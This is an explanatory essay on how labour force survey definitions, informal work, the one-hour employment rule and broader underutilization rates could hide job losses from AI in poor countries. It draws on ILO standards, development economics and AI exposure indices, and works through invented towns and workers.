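# Why headline unemployment may miss AI displacement in economies dominated by informal work

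## Why unemployment is low where most work is informal

The United Nations' International Labour Organization (ILO) expects the global unemployment rate to stay at about 4.9 per cent in 2026, with some 186 million people out of work. It expects about 2.1 billion people to work informally, with little social protection or job security (Lennon, 2026, *Global employment stable but decent jobs in short supply*, UN News). That is roughly eleven informal workers for every unemployed person. Nearly 300 million workers live in extreme poverty, on less than $3 a day.

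In many poor countries, unemployment can be low even when decent work is severely scarce. If artificial intelligence (AI) takes paid work away from people there, the unemployment rate governments and newspapers follow most closely may hardly move.

### The basic terms

Statisticians divide people of working age into three groups. The employed have some paid work, including work for themselves. The unemployed have no paid work, are looking for it and could start. The employed and the unemployed make up the labour force. Everyone else is outside it, including many students, people who keep house and people who have stopped looking for work. The unemployment rate is the share of the labour force that is unemployed, and the participation rate is the share of the working-age population that is in the labour force.

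Employment is defined so broadly that a bank manager and a woman who sells phone credit from a folding table each count as one employed person.

Informal employment is work that formal arrangements such as registration, labour law and social protection do not cover, in law or in practice. Street vendors, day labourers and maids paid in cash are typical examples, but a registered company can also employ people informally if it gives them no contract or social insurance. According to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and employment*, 57.8 per cent of the world's workers were informal in 2024. In the least developed countries, the share was 93.8 per cent among women and 86.4 per cent among men.

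The share of workers who are informal varies widely by region. According to ILO figures reported by Lennon, it is nearly nine in ten in sub-Saharan Africa, 51.1 per cent in Latin America and the Caribbean, 31.5 per cent in Central and Western Asia, and 3.6 per cent in northern, southern and western Europe. By income group, it is 90.2 per cent in low-income countries and 83.4 per cent in lower-middle-income ones, as Macao News reported from the same ILO study.

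Unemployment can also fall while informality rises. According to the UN Statistics Division, the global unemployment rate fell from 6.0 per cent in 2015 to a record low of 5.0 per cent in 2024, while the informal share of employment rose slightly. Someone looking only at unemployment would have concluded that labour markets had improved.

### Why people without jobs find some kind of work

People who lose a job can spend some months looking for another if the state pays unemployment benefits. Without benefits or household savings, they have to earn money right away and fit the search around that work.

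Liboreiro (2023), in *Estimating disguised unemployment in major middle-income countries*, describes a labour market with two parts. Large modern businesses set wages by institutional rules or for reasons of internal efficiency, and outsiders cannot get in by offering to work for less. In the small-scale traditional part, anyone can find work by accepting whatever income it brings. Without adequate benefits, people who fail to get a modern job have to take traditional work. The traditional part becomes overcrowded, and people with similar skills earn very different amounts.

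The British economist Joan Robinson called this problem disguised unemployment in 1936, with rich countries in mind. *Disguised Unemployment and Underemployment* (Streeten, 1989) recounts that during the Great Depression, men who had lost regular jobs turned to carrying bags, doing small services or selling matches in the Strand in London. Streeten restates Robinson's reasoning with two sectors, one where money wages do not fall and another where many people work for themselves and incomes are flexible. When demand drops, the first sector sheds workers and the second can take them in at lower and lower earnings, so nobody need end up visibly jobless. Robinson herself, quoted by Liboreiro, wrote that disguised unemployment is "a special case of a change in relative wages". On her account, the loss of good jobs can lower people's earnings without changing the number of people at work.

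Economists soon applied Robinson's idea of disguised unemployment to poor countries. Her match sellers had once worked in car plants, so their new work was clearly worse than their old jobs. Benanav's *The origins of informality* (2019) points out that match sellers in Cuba or Indonesia were unlikely ever to have held a factory job, which left no obvious standard for comparison. After the Second World War, an absolute definition became popular instead. It counted people as disguised unemployed if they could leave their work without reducing total output, typically because a family farm had more workers than it needed. Gleason's 1959 article *Chronic Underemployment* notes that this differs greatly from Robinson's concept, which concerned a temporary slump and workers whose output could lie anywhere from nothing to just below that of the job they had lost.

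Robinson's version fits AI better, at least for people who lose a job they already had. A former call-centre agent who now sells snacks has a previous wage that is, in principle, easy to compare with present earnings.

The best-known account of surplus labour in poor countries, W. Arthur Lewis's *Economic Development with Unlimited Supplies of Labour* (1954), argued that in countries such as Egypt, India and Jamaica the supply of workers at a subsistence wage exceeded the demand. Lewis saw this surplus well beyond farming, among dock workers, jobbing gardeners and young men who rushed to carry travellers' bags. He thought that halving their number would often leave output unchanged. He also included petty traders, who each made a few sales a day in markets crowded with stalls, and domestic servants, who made up 16 per cent of the population of Barbados.

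Lewis also described employers who hid unemployment by keeping workers they did not need. Offices kept messengers who did almost nothing, and even in a severe slump people expected an employer to hold on to his workers, since "the only form of unemployment assistance is the charity of relatives". This practice makes dismissals due to AI slower and less visible. In Lewis's account, the commercially minded firms that he expected to drive growth instead hire only as long as each additional worker brings in at least the wage.

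Lewis did not think machines were a major source of surplus workers. Karl Marx had argued that rising efficiency would throw workers into a "reserve army" of the unemployed. Lewis disagreed because, in his reading of the record up to his own time, capital accumulation had shrunk that reserve. His essay is therefore good evidence about where surplus workers go in a poor economy, but it does not support the idea that technology will create more of them.

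Official unemployment in Japan was around 1 per cent in the 1950s, but estimates of disguised unemployment collected by Gleason ranged from about 2 million to 10 million people, or 5 to 25 per cent of the labour force, depending on the definition. A deliberately cautious estimate for 1955, by the economist Shigeto Tsuru, was 2.64 million. It consisted of 2.02 million business owners, farmers and family helpers who counted as employed, 120,000 wage earners stuck in part-time work, and 500,000 people outside the labour force who wanted a full-time job. Even this estimate was uncertain, because its largest single component, a million surplus farmers, was based on little more than general agreement that about 16 per cent of farm owners were superfluous.

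According to Benanav, the ILO tried and failed through the 1950s and 1960s to turn disguised unemployment into a regular statistic. The standard test for unemployment was whether a person had taken steps to find a job. In poor countries most people had taken none, because there were few jobs to look for and they had made work for themselves. When interviewers in the Philippines asked people whether they wanted more work, even full-time wage earners in the cities tended to say yes, because their pay was so low. In Puerto Rico, statisticians simply decided that all small farmers were underemployed. A 1957 conference of labour statisticians agreed to standardise only the measurement of visible underemployment, meaning part-time workers who wanted full-time work. It put off the question of people who worked long hours for very little. By the early 1970s the ILO was moving to the idea of employment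 in the informal sector instead.

Informal employment is not a direct substitute for the older measure. Liboreiro stresses that neither implies the other. An informal worker may produce as much as a formal one and only be avoiding tax, while a subsidised formal job can hide unemployment. Some economists also attribute the pay gaps in poor countries to differences in skill that surveys do not record, or in how unpleasant the work is. A rise in informal work after a wave of layoffs would therefore suggest hidden unemployment, but earnings data would also be needed.

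### Is open unemployment a luxury?

By the 1970s many development economists treated open unemployment as something only the better-off could afford. An OECD review, *Unemployment in developing countries*, breaks this "luxury unemployment" view into three propositions: the poor cannot afford to be unemployed; labour markets in developing countries are open and flexible enough that anyone can find some work; and unemployment therefore reflects a search for well-paid jobs by people who can afford to search.

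Reviews of the evidence disagree about the luxury unemployment hypothesis. Sinclair and Udall (1982), in *The 'luxury unemployment' hypothesis*, surveyed labour market, migration and education studies from Africa, Asia and Latin America and found much of the material consistent with it. They advised governments to rely less on the open unemployment rate. The OECD review found large and growing numbers of poor people among the unemployed, and many young people who had great difficulty finding any work, let alone regular work. It concluded that economists should drop the hypothesis.

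Few people dispute that the poor feel pressure to earn. I think the disagreement is mostly about whether some work is always available to them. This is an empirical question, and the answer probably differs between a rural district and a crowded city.

### Evidence from 84 countries

*Unemployment and Development* (Feng, Lagakos and Rauch, 2023) is the broadest test of the underlying pattern. It uses 199 nationally representative surveys and censuses, most from the 1990s and 2000s, covering 84 countries between 1960 and 2015. Of these countries, 23 were in the poorest quarter of the world. The paper looks mainly at adults aged 25 to 54. It counts people as unemployed if they had no work and had recently searched for some, and it counts self-employment as work.

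Average unemployment was 2.5 per cent in the poorest quarter of countries and 8.7 per cent in the richest quarter. A country about 2.7 times as rich as another had, on average, an unemployment rate 1.8 percentage points higher. The pattern held for men and women, in towns and in the countryside, and when Feng and colleagues kept only the 131 most comparable surveys. Unemployment still varied widely among countries with similar incomes, so poor countries tend to have low unemployment but do not always have it.

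Education changes the picture. Here "low" means that a person did not finish secondary school.

| Countries by income | Unemployment, low education | Unemployment, high education |
|---|---|---|
| Poorest quarter | 2.7% | 4.9% |
| Second quarter | 8.1% | 7.7% |
| Third quarter | 9.5% | 6.2% |
| Richest quarter | 14.3% | 7.3% |

In surveys that record education, unemployment rises steeply with national income among less educated people but shows no reliable trend among the more educated. More educated people are more likely to be unemployed than less educated people in nearly all of the poorest countries, but less likely in all of the richest.

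People in poor countries are seldom openly unemployed partly because there are few modern jobs worth waiting for. The lack of unemployment benefits explains only a small part of the difference from rich countries. Feng and colleagues built a model in which people can look for a modern job while unemployed or, less intensively, while self-employed. The least able do not search, because they earn more in self-employment than they would in a modern job. Those in the middle search while working for themselves, and the most able give up self-employment to search full time. When countries in the model differed only in the generosity of benefits, unemployment varied about one fifth as much as it does in reality. When they differed only in productivity, with modern jobs far more productive relative to self-employment in rich countries, the model reproduced most of the pattern.

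One objection is that other data show no such pattern. Feng and colleagues found essentially no relationship with income when they ran the same comparison on the ILO's modelled unemployment estimates for 2014. They argue that those estimates mix incompatible definitions, since some cover only big cities and others leave out the self-employed or first-time job seekers. I find this persuasive, but it means that unemployment rates in international tables may not be comparable.

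The education result weakens the simple argument that headline unemployment misses AI displacement. If the jobs at risk belong mainly to people who finished secondary school, those workers are in the group most likely to be counted as unemployed in poor countries. The later discussion of people who wait for a better job returns to this.

### What AI displacement would look like

Here, AI displacement means the loss of paid work because AI does tasks that people did. It can happen through dismissal, as when a call centre installs a chatbot and lets half its agents go. It can also happen through reduced hiring. If a bank that used to recruit forty clerks a year now recruits ten, no one loses a job, but thirty people who would have been hired do something else. This form is closest to the warning in the ILO's 2026 report, as Lennon describes it, that AI could make it harder for educated young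 people in high-income countries to find work. Displacement can also mean fewer or cheaper orders. A freelance translator may get half as many texts, or the same number at a lower rate because clients now want only a check of a machine's draft.

In a hypothetical town of 1,000 working-age people, 570 are employed and 30 are unemployed, so the unemployment rate is 5.0 per cent and the participation rate is 60 per cent. If 20 office workers then lose their jobs to AI, the effect on the unemployment rate depends on what they do next.

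| What the 20 do | Employed | Unemployed | Unemployment rate | Participation rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, with no other work | 550 | 50 | 8.3% | 60% |
| Take up informal work | 570 | 30 | 5.0% | 60% |
| Stop looking for work | 550 | 30 | 5.2% | 58% |

The same loss of 20 office jobs raises the unemployment rate by more than three points in one case and leaves it unchanged in another. If 20 translators lose half their orders instead, none of the numbers in the table changes.

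The argument that headline unemployment may miss AI displacement in these economies then comes down to three claims, each of which could turn out to be false:

1. People whom AI displaces do not stay jobless for long. Surveys that return to the same people over several months can test this, and it would fail if many of them were still searching, with no work of any kind, half a year later. Educated workers with families who can support them are the likeliest exception.
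2. Surveys count most displaced people as employed or as outside the labour force. This would fail if the unemployment rate rose by about as much as the loss of formal jobs would predict.
3. The damage appears in hours, pay and participation. If all of these held steady after a clear fall in formal jobs in the occupations AI affects, the likelier reading would be that people had found comparable work, and that there was little damage for the headline rate to miss.

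## How a labour force survey decides who is unemployed

To produce official unemployment figures, interviewers visit a sample of households and ask what each adult did in a recent week. Statisticians then sort the answers by fixed rules, regardless of whether people call themselves unemployed. Countries without a dedicated labour force survey take the answers from other household surveys or from a census, according to Our World in Data's *Work and Employment*.

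The rules for who counts as unemployed come from the International Conference of Labour Statisticians (ICLS), which the ILO hosts roughly every five years. The 13th conference, in 1982, set the definitions that most countries used for the next three decades. The 19th replaced them with its *Resolution concerning statistics of work, employment and labour underutilization* (2013). The 21st made small changes in its *Resolution to amend the 19th ICLS resolution concerning statistics of work* (2023) and passed a separate resolution on informality. National statistics offices adopt these standards at their own pace, and some depart from them.

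### The questions in order

The first question is whether a person worked for pay or profit for at least one hour in the past seven days. Payment in kind counts, and so does money not yet received. The money can also go to the household instead of the worker, so a nephew who serves customers in his uncle's shop counts as employed even if only the uncle handles the takings.

People who have a job but were away from it that week can count as employed too. This includes people on holiday or sick leave. When an employer has sent workers home because business is slack, statisticians also check whether the worker is still paid, how long the absence has lasted (generally no more than three months), or both. So if a call centre sends its agents home for six weeks on reduced pay while it tries out a chatbot, they still count as employed and unemployment does not rise. Someone laid off indefinitely,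 with no assurance of getting the job back, no longer counts as employed.

Anyone who passes this first test counts as employed, whatever they answer later. Under what statisticians call the priority rule, employment takes precedence over unemployment, and unemployment over being outside the labour force. A man who sold snacks for three hours and applied for forty jobs in the same week therefore counts as employed.

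People who did no such work are then asked whether they looked for work in the past four weeks. The 2013 resolution counts a wide range of activities as job search, including asking friends or relatives for help, turning up at factory gates, looking for land or premises, applying for a business licence, answering an online advertisement and updating a profile on a networking site. Looking for casual or informal work counts as much as looking for a government job.

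The last question is whether the person could have started work during the reference week or shortly after it, within a total of no more than two weeks. Those who searched and could start are unemployed, and nearly everyone else is outside the labour force. A person who could start now and has already arranged to start a job within about three months also counts as unemployed, even without having searched. So does a person who has taken steps to work abroad and is waiting to leave.

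None of these questions concerns informality. The definition of work covers formal and informal activities, and even illegal ones. Surveys establish informality afterwards, with further questions to people already classed as employed. For years, the terms *informal sector*, *informal employment* and *informal economy* came from different resolutions that did not fit together. *Informal Work and How to Measure It* (2024), a working paper from the Global Labour University, describes the revision that led the 2023 conference to adopt a new resolution unanimously. The new resolution may make a move from a bank to a street stall easier to see in the tables on informality, but the move still does not show up in the unemployment rate.

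### The one-hour rule

The Philippines had an unemployment rate of 3.1 per cent in June 2024. That September, an official of the Department of Labor and Employment (DOLE) told a Senate budget hearing that one hour of work in the reference period was enough for a Filipino to count as employed. Mangaluz (2024) reports in *DOLE*, published by the news site Philstar.com, that senators asked why the definition was so loose. Senator Loren Legarda said that the statistics "do not align with reality". The Center for Trade Union and Human Rights (CTUHR), a labour NGO, argued in *DOLE's employment definition harmful to Pinoys* (2024) that an hour of employment is not decent work, that the ILO's authorship of the rule does not make it compatible with workers' rights, and that the official employment rate hides much real unemployment and underemployment.

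The Philippine Bureau of Labor and Employment Statistics' *Understanding the "One Hour" Criterion in the International Standard Definition of Employment* (2011) gives two reasons for counting anyone who worked at least one hour as employed, both from a 1990 ILO manual. The first is consistency with national accounts, since even an hour's work adds to national output and a count of workers meant to correspond to that output has to include whoever did it. The second is that unemployment means a total lack of work. If the threshold were ten hours, people who had worked nine would count as unemployed despite having had some work. The 2013 International Conference of Labour Statisticians kept the rule, reasoning that it captures part-time, temporary, casual and sporadic work, and all the labour that goes into production.

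The argument from national accounts has weakened since 2013. *Who Is Employed?* (Gaddis, Oseni and colleagues, 2022) points out that the new definition of employment no longer matches the boundary of production in national accounts. Maize that a family grows and eats still counts towards GDP, but growing it no longer counts as employment. Statisticians can still measure total labour input, but they have to add several kinds of work together.

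Defining unemployment as a total lack of work is a choice, and some countries have chosen differently. According to the Philippine bureau, countries had used or proposed other minimum amounts of work for counting someone as employed, including one day in Malaysia, 13 hours in Austria and most of the reference period in Syria.

How much does the choice matter? The bureau looked at the Philippine survey for 2009, when 35.1 million people were employed.

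| Hours worked in the week | Share of the employed |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.1% |
| 2 to 7 hours | 2.4% |
| 8 to 19 hours | 10.8% |
| 20 to 39 hours | 23.6% |
| 40 hours or more | 61.4% |
| Had a job but did not work that week | 1.6% |

If the threshold had been eight hours and everyone below it had been counted as unemployed, the unemployment rate would have risen by at most 2.5 percentage points. The actual rise would have been much smaller, because most of these people would have failed the search test. Only 28 per cent of those who worked a single hour wanted more work, and only a third of that group had looked for it. If the same proportions held for everyone under eight hours, about 80,000 more people would have been counted as unemployed, or 0.2 per cent of the workforce.

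The critics are right that the rule is loose, but raising the threshold by a few hours would have changed the unemployment rate little in 2009. Only a threshold of about 20 hours would change the rate much, and it would count many ordinary part-time workers as unemployed.

The 2009 figures may be a poor guide to people who lose work to AI, because the one-hour workers that year were an unusual group. Thirty-five per cent were managers, proprietors or supervisors, and 39 per cent were 55 or older. Many probably had other income and liked short hours. A translator who has lost most of her orders would be far more likely to want more work and to be looking for it. If people like her became common, the one-hour rule would hide more lost work than it did in 2009.

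The 1982 conference itself recommended publishing hours of work alongside employment, to show who was barely employed. This addresses much of the NGO's complaint without redefining unemployment, but it helps little when ministers and newspapers quote only the headline rate.

### When growing food stopped being employment

Under the 1982 rules, a woman who grew cassava only for her family counted as employed. By 2013 many statisticians thought that this made the figures nearly useless in farming countries. According to an ILO (2015) note on the new standards, they complained that employment estimates were unrealistically high and hardly responded to policy. They also complained that nobody in subsistence farming could count as unemployed, because employment takes priority over unemployment.

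The 2013 conference narrowed employment to work for pay or profit. Producing mainly for one's own household became a separate category, own-use production work, as did unpaid trainee work and volunteer work. The classification depends on whether producers say their output is intended mainly for sale or for their own household. A farmer who grows food mainly for her family is therefore not counted as employed on the basis of that work, even if she sells the surplus.

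Suppose a district has 1,000 people of working age. Of these, 500 work for pay or profit, 300 only grow food for their families, 20 are unemployed and 180 are in none of these groups. Thirty of the food growers have looked for paid work in the past month and could start at once.

| | 1982 rules | 2013 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Employed | 800 | 500 |
| Unemployed | 20 | 50 |
| Outside the labour force | 180 | 450 |
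| Unemployment rate | 2.4% | 9.1% |
| Participation rate | 82% | 55% |

Nobody in the district has done anything differently. Even if none of the growers had looked for work, the unemployment rate would have risen to 3.8 per cent, because the same 20 unemployed people would be a larger share of a smaller labour force.

In Rwanda, women's recorded labour force participation rate fell from 84 per cent in 2014 to 52 per cent in 2019. In the World Bank's *Has women's LFP rate in Rwanda fallen*, the economist Kathleen Beegle guessed, without checking the underlying data, that the measurement had changed and women's work had not. Data2X's *Fulfilling the Promise of Better Data on Gender and Work* (2021), which draws on a Rwandan case study, supports her. Men and women had almost the same participation rate before the change in measurement, and a gap of nearly 20 points after it. In Myanmar, by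 contrast, the new definitions barely altered the size of the labour force, perhaps because people there mix farming for sale with farming for food.

Gaddis and colleagues examined surveys from Ghana, Malawi and Nigeria. In parts of Malawi and Nigeria, 70 to 80 per cent of farmers were producing mainly for their families at the start of the growing season, so their farming no longer counted as employment. In parts of Ghana the share was about a quarter. Many of these farmers still counted as employed because they also did at least an hour of paid work. Farmers are more likely to report producing for sale at the end of the season than at the beginning, so the date of a survey affects how many people it counts as employed.

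Interviewers also struggle with the wording of questions. When the ILO tested new questionnaires in ten countries, it found that farmers think more readily of what they do than of what they intend to do with the harvest. The phrase "work for profit" meant different things in different cultures, even when it was translated well.

The new rules also produce some odd results in statistics by industry. The World Bank's *Working hard and not being counted?* notes that a smallholder who spends most of her time growing her own food, but makes bricks or runs a small shop on the side, now appears as a worker in industry or services. Among men in rural Nigeria, according to Beegle, farming's share of employment drops from 60 to 33 per cent under the new definition. Office work then makes up a larger share of employment even if the number of office jobs stays the same, which matters for any estimate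 of how much of a country's employment AI could affect.

The change makes the headline rate somewhat more sensitive to displacement, because subsistence farming is a common fallback for people who lose other work. Under the 1982 rules, a bank clerk who lost her job and went home to grow food on her parents' land counted as employed again once she had worked an hour. Under the 2013 rules she is not employed, and she counts as unemployed if she is looking for a job and could take one. Gaddis and colleagues doubt that many farmers will meet both conditions. If she has given up looking, she is still left out of the unemployment rate, but the participation rate falls.

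This applies only where the new rules are in use. Gaddis and colleagues found that 13 of 48 countries in sub-Saharan Africa switched between 2016 and 2019, according to World Bank records they checked in April 2022, though others may have switched without being recorded. Practice was also inconsistent before 2013, when only about 40 per cent of countries counted people producing goods for their own use as employed, according to Data2X. The 2013 conference therefore asked countries that change their definitions to publish both series for at least a year. Rwanda published both until users were familiar with the new one.

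### Four rates instead of one

The 2013 conference also created a family of four rates, LU1 to LU4, where LU stands for labour underutilization. They use four quantities:

- U is the number of unemployed people.
- T is the number of people in time-related underemployment. They have a job, worked fewer hours than a set threshold, want more hours and could work them.
- P is the potential labour force. These people have no job and meet one of the two conditions for unemployment: they search but cannot start yet, or they want a job and could start but have not searched.
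- L is the labour force, employed and unemployed together.

The four rates are then, as percentages:

LU1 = U / L

LU2 = (T + U) / L

LU3 = (U + P) / (L + P)

LU4 = (T + U + P) / (L + P)

LU1 is the headline unemployment rate. LU2 has the same denominator because people in T have jobs and are therefore already in L. People in P are outside the labour force, so LU3 and LU4 add them to the denominator as well as the numerator. The sum L + P is the extended labour force.

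In the town of 1,000 from the previous section, 570 people are employed and 30 are unemployed. Suppose 60 of the employed are short of hours and 50 people are in the potential labour force.

- LU1 = 30 / 600 = 5.0 per cent
- LU2 = (60 + 30) / 600 = 15.0 per cent
- LU3 = (30 + 50) / (600 + 50) = 12.3 per cent
- LU4 = (60 + 30 + 50) / (600 + 50) = 21.5 per cent

The gap between the narrowest and the broadest rate can be just as wide in real countries. In Rwanda's 2019 survey, according to Data2X, 21.2 per cent of employed women and 14.7 per cent of employed men were in time-related underemployment. LU3 was 47.4 per cent for women and 31.7 per cent for men. The raw data file, described in the International Household Survey Network's *Labor Force survey 2019* (2021), contains 4,412 unemployed people, 5,491 in time-related underemployment and 9,590 in the potential labour force. These are unweighted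 counts of people interviewed, so they only roughly reflect proportions in the population. Still, counting only the unemployed would have missed more than three quarters of the people the survey identified as short of work.

Broader rates are not always high, however. Myanmar's LU3 was about 1 per cent in 2019. Either very few people there were waiting for a job or nearly everyone had found some kind of work, and LU3 does not distinguish between the two.

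LU4 also misses people who work enough hours but earn too little. A street trader who works 60 hours a week and earns half of what she made in an office is not short of hours, so none of the four rates includes her. The 1957 conference put off the question of how to treat people in her position, and labour statisticians put it off again in 2013. Their 2013 resolution says that countries should also measure inadequate income, and they asked the ILO to keep working on a method for a future conference.

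### The jobs gap

The ILO has a broader measure, the jobs gap, which covers everyone who wants a job and does not have one. It is made up of the unemployed, the potential labour force and a third group that the 2013 conference named willing non-jobseekers. People in this last group want a job but have not looked for one and could not start one soon, often because they are caring for someone. The jobs gap rate is the jobs gap divided by the sum of the jobs gap and the number of employed people.

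If the town has 30 willing non-jobseekers, its jobs gap is 30 + 50 + 30 = 110 people, and the rate is 110 / (110 + 570), or 16.2 per cent. The jobs gap includes the willing non-jobseekers, whom LU4 omits, but its rate is lower than LU4 because it leaves out the 60 people who have a job with too few hours.

The ILO projects a global jobs gap of 408 million people in 2026, of whom 185.8 million would be unemployed, according to a summary of its annual report in Altiorem's *World of work series*. The other 222 million or so would want a job but not count as unemployed.

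The difference is greatest in poor countries. Gomis, Carrillo and colleagues (2023), in *New data shine light on gender gaps in the labour market*, compared the two measures for 2022. Unemployment rates were much alike everywhere: the highest, among women in lower-middle-income countries, was 6.2 per cent, and the lowest, among men in rich countries, was 4.3 per cent. The jobs gap varied far more:

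| Countries by income | Jobs gap rate, men | Jobs gap rate, women |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 16.6% | 24.9% |
| Lower-middle | 11.0% | 17.4% |
| High | 7.4% | 9.6% |

In the global jobs gap, 35 per cent of the women were unemployed, compared with 52 per cent of the men. Gomis and colleagues attribute much of this difference to unpaid care, which leaves little time to search and makes it hard to start a job at a week's notice. If AI takes women's jobs, the unemployment rate may therefore miss a larger share of the loss.

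These are modelled estimates, which fill in missing countries and years, so small differences between countries deserve little weight. But unemployment rates are nearly the same in rich and poor countries, while the jobs gap is more than twice as large in poor ones, and that contrast is too large to dismiss for that reason.

### Six people who lost work to AI

The six people below are invented. Each had full-time work that AI has since taken over, and each gives honest answers to an interviewer.

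| Now | Classification | Rates that include them as short of work |
|---|---|---|
| A former call-centre agent sells phone credit six hours a week and wants more hours | Employed, time-related underemployed | LU2, LU4 |
| A former clerk works full weeks in her brother's shop and draws no wage | Employed | None |
| A graduate who lost a junior copywriting job has stopped applying, but would take a job tomorrow | Outside the labour force, in the potential labour force | LU3, LU4, jobs gap |
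| A freelance translator had one order this week, which took three hours, and wants more | Employed, time-related underemployed | LU2, LU4 |
| A former data-entry worker applies for jobs every week and could start at once | Unemployed | All four, and the jobs gap |
| A former transcriber wants a job but is caring for her father, has not looked and could not start | Outside the labour force, willing non-jobseeker | Jobs gap |

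One of the six people is unemployed, and three are employed. LU4 includes four of the six, more than any other measure of labour underutilisation. The clerk is in none of these measures, because working for her family's profit counts as employment and she works full weeks.

Small changes in the stories would move people between categories. If the graduate had asked an aunt last month whether her office was hiring, he would be unemployed, because asking relatives counts as job search. If the phone-credit seller stood at her table for 45 hours a week, she would drop out of LU2 and LU4, however little she earned. The translator would be harder to classify in a week with no orders. Slack work is one of the reasons for absence that need a further test, so she might still count as employed. The 2013 conference recommended measuring slack work among the self-employed separately to address this kind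 of problem.

Respondents can also give wrong answers in good faith. The 2015 ILO note warns that surveys have trouble finding people in casual work and small jobs. Some respondents do not think of a few hours' selling as work, and one member of a household often answers for the rest. The phone-credit seller might tell the interviewer that she has no job, and if she were also looking for one, the survey would record her as unemployed. Such errors raise the unemployment rate, which partly offsets the effect of the one-hour rule.

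To see how this affects the rates, suppose that five people of each type live in the town of 1,000. At first, all 30 were among the 570 employed and had enough hours. Afterwards, 555 people are employed, 70 of them short of hours, and 35 are unemployed. There are 55 people in the potential labour force and 35 willing non-jobseekers.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| LU1 (unemployment rate) | 5.0% | 5.9% |
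| LU2 | 15.0% | 17.8% |
| LU3 | 12.3% | 14.0% |
| LU4 | 21.5% | 24.8% |
| Jobs gap rate | 16.2% | 18.4% |

If all 30 had spent their days looking for work, the unemployment rate would have doubled to 10.0 per cent. Instead it rises by less than one percentage point, which a reader could easily mistake for ordinary fluctuation, while LU4 rises by more than three points. The equal split between the six types is arbitrary, and evidence is needed to show how displaced people actually divide among them.

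### Who publishes the broader rates

The 2013 conference asked every country to publish more than one of the four rates, choosing those that suit its circumstances. It is unclear how many poorer countries do so. One indication is *Composite rate of labour underutilization (LU4) by sex and disability status*, a table from the ILO's statistical database that DBnomics republishes. As of February 2024 it covered at least 38 countries and territories, most of them low- or middle-income, including Bangladesh, Ethiopia, Ghana, Indonesia, Pakistan and Senegal.

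This count is a minimum for LU4, since the table includes only places with figures broken down by disability. It also covers only what the ILO holds, and a national statistics office may well leave LU4 out of its own press releases. When the standards were new, some offices could not have calculated the rates because their questionnaires did not always ask who wanted more hours, or whether people without a job wanted one and could start.

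Policymakers do not always use the figures a survey publishes, either. Rwanda's 2019 employment policy aimed to reduce labour underutilization and made shrinking the potential labour force a priority. Yet the case study behind the Data2X report found that Rwandan policy documents made less use of the survey's figures on working hours and earnings than of the participation rate.

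## Which jobs AI reaches in a mostly informal economy

Generative AI, which produces text, images and computer code, can do information work such as drafting a letter or checking a ledger, but not manual work such as weeding a field or frying dough at a roadside stall. Most workers in poor countries do manual work, so AI should reach a smaller share of them than of workers in rich countries. Economists estimate that share with exposure indices, which score occupations by how much of the work AI could do or help with.

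### How an exposure index is made

Most of the estimates below use an index that the ILO and NASK, a Polish national research institute, published in 2025. The index starts from nearly 30,000 tasks in Poland's official list of occupations, which maps onto the international classification. Each task's score combines a survey of 1,640 workers, expert checks and the output of AI models. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) explains that the score reflects how feasible people think it is to automate the task with generative AI.

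Two numbers then describe each occupation: the mean of its task scores and their standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary. Suppose a payroll clerk has five tasks that score 0.60, 0.65, 0.65, 0.65 and 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1. The mean is 0.65 and the standard deviation about 0.03, so AI could do much of every part of the job. A shop manager's five tasks score 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, with a mean of 0.40 and a standard deviation of 0.26. AI could write her orders and keep her accounts, but somebody still has to unload the van and calm an angry customer, so an employer could more easily do without the clerk.

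The index uses the two numbers to sort occupations into six categories. Occupations in the top four, called gradients, count as exposed.

| Category | Mean score | Variation between tasks | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not exposed | Very low | Low | Most farm work |
| Minimal exposure | Low | A few tasks score higher | |
| Gradients 1 and 2 | Low to moderate | High | Shop assistants, drivers, office managers |
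| Gradient 3 | Significant | Lower | Accountants, software developers |
| Gradient 4 | Highest | Low | Payroll, bookkeeping and data-entry clerks |

In gradients 1 and 2, AI is more likely to assist workers than to replace them. The risk of automation is higher in gradients 3 and 4. Some evidence supports using the variation in exposure across tasks as well as the mean. Gmyrek and colleagues cite an American study by Hampole and others, which found that demand for workers fell as the average exposure of their tasks rose but was higher where exposure varied more between tasks.

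The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* compares six measures of jobs' exposure to AI from three research teams and finds correlations of 0.55 to 0.91 between them. The agreement is only modestly reassuring, because researchers build most such indices in much the same way, so the indices could share the same mistakes. The scores rest partly on judgement, describe jobs at one point in time, and do not record whether anyone uses AI. AI has also improved quickly since 2025, so the scores for office work are more likely to be too low than too high.

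### Exposure in rich and poor countries

Gmyrek and colleagues applied the index to 135 countries with about two thirds of the world's workers. They had individual survey records for about 50 of those countries. For the rest, they used coarser tables of occupations and filled in the detail from a similar country. China is missing, so the sample covers less than a third of employment in upper-middle-income countries.

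About 32 per cent of employment in high-income countries is exposed to AI, compared with about 15 per cent in low-income ones. The share is 30 per cent or more in the United States and France, and 10 per cent or less in Ethiopia and Zimbabwe. Most of the difference comes from gradients 3 and 4, because rich countries employ far more clerks and professionals. Fewer than 3 per cent of workers in low-income countries are in those two gradients. Jobs in gradients 1 and 2 are spread more evenly, since every country has shop assistants and drivers.

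Among people with a college education, the share working in jobs exposed to AI is only slightly lower in low-income countries (32.5 per cent) than in high-income countries (37.7 per cent). Average exposure is low in poor countries mainly because so few people there have a college education or the kind of work that goes with it.

### Small buffer, big bottlenecks

Most AI tools require an internet connection, so Gmyrek and colleagues split exposed workers into those with and without access. They used survey answers for 32 countries and a statistical model for others. Where they could check the model, it classified 83 per cent of people correctly.

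In Mali, 12 per cent of jobs are exposed to AI, but only a tenth of the people who hold them have internet access, so 1.2 per cent of workers are both exposed and connected. Shop assistants make up 6.7 per cent of employment in Poland and 5.1 per cent in Guinea-Bissau. Nearly all of Poland's shop assistants are online, compared with 4.3 per cent of Guinea-Bissau's. Across the countries studied, people without internet access hold 66.9 million of the 441.8 million jobs that AI could assist. The true number is probably higher, because many of the poorest countries lack good data.

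Poor internet connections offer little protection from automation, because the few people in poor countries whose jobs AI could automate mostly work in offices and are already online. Among college-educated workers in low-income countries, 13.2 per cent are in gradients 3 and 4, and 72 per cent of those have internet access. Gmyrek and colleagues call this pattern "small buffer, big bottlenecks". Job losses could arrive quickly, while the gains would come only once the necessary cables, electricity and devices are in place.

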